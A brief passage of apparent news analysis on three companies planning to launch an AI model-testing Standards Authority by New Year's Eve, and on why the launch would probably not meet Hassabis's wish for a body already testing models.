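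If the three companies launch the Standards Authority by New Year's Eve, they will meet their own deadline but probably not Hassabis's, because he wanted an organization that was already testing models. The new body would first have to hire evaluators, write its standards and agree with each lab on access, and the founders could announce a launch before doing any of that.
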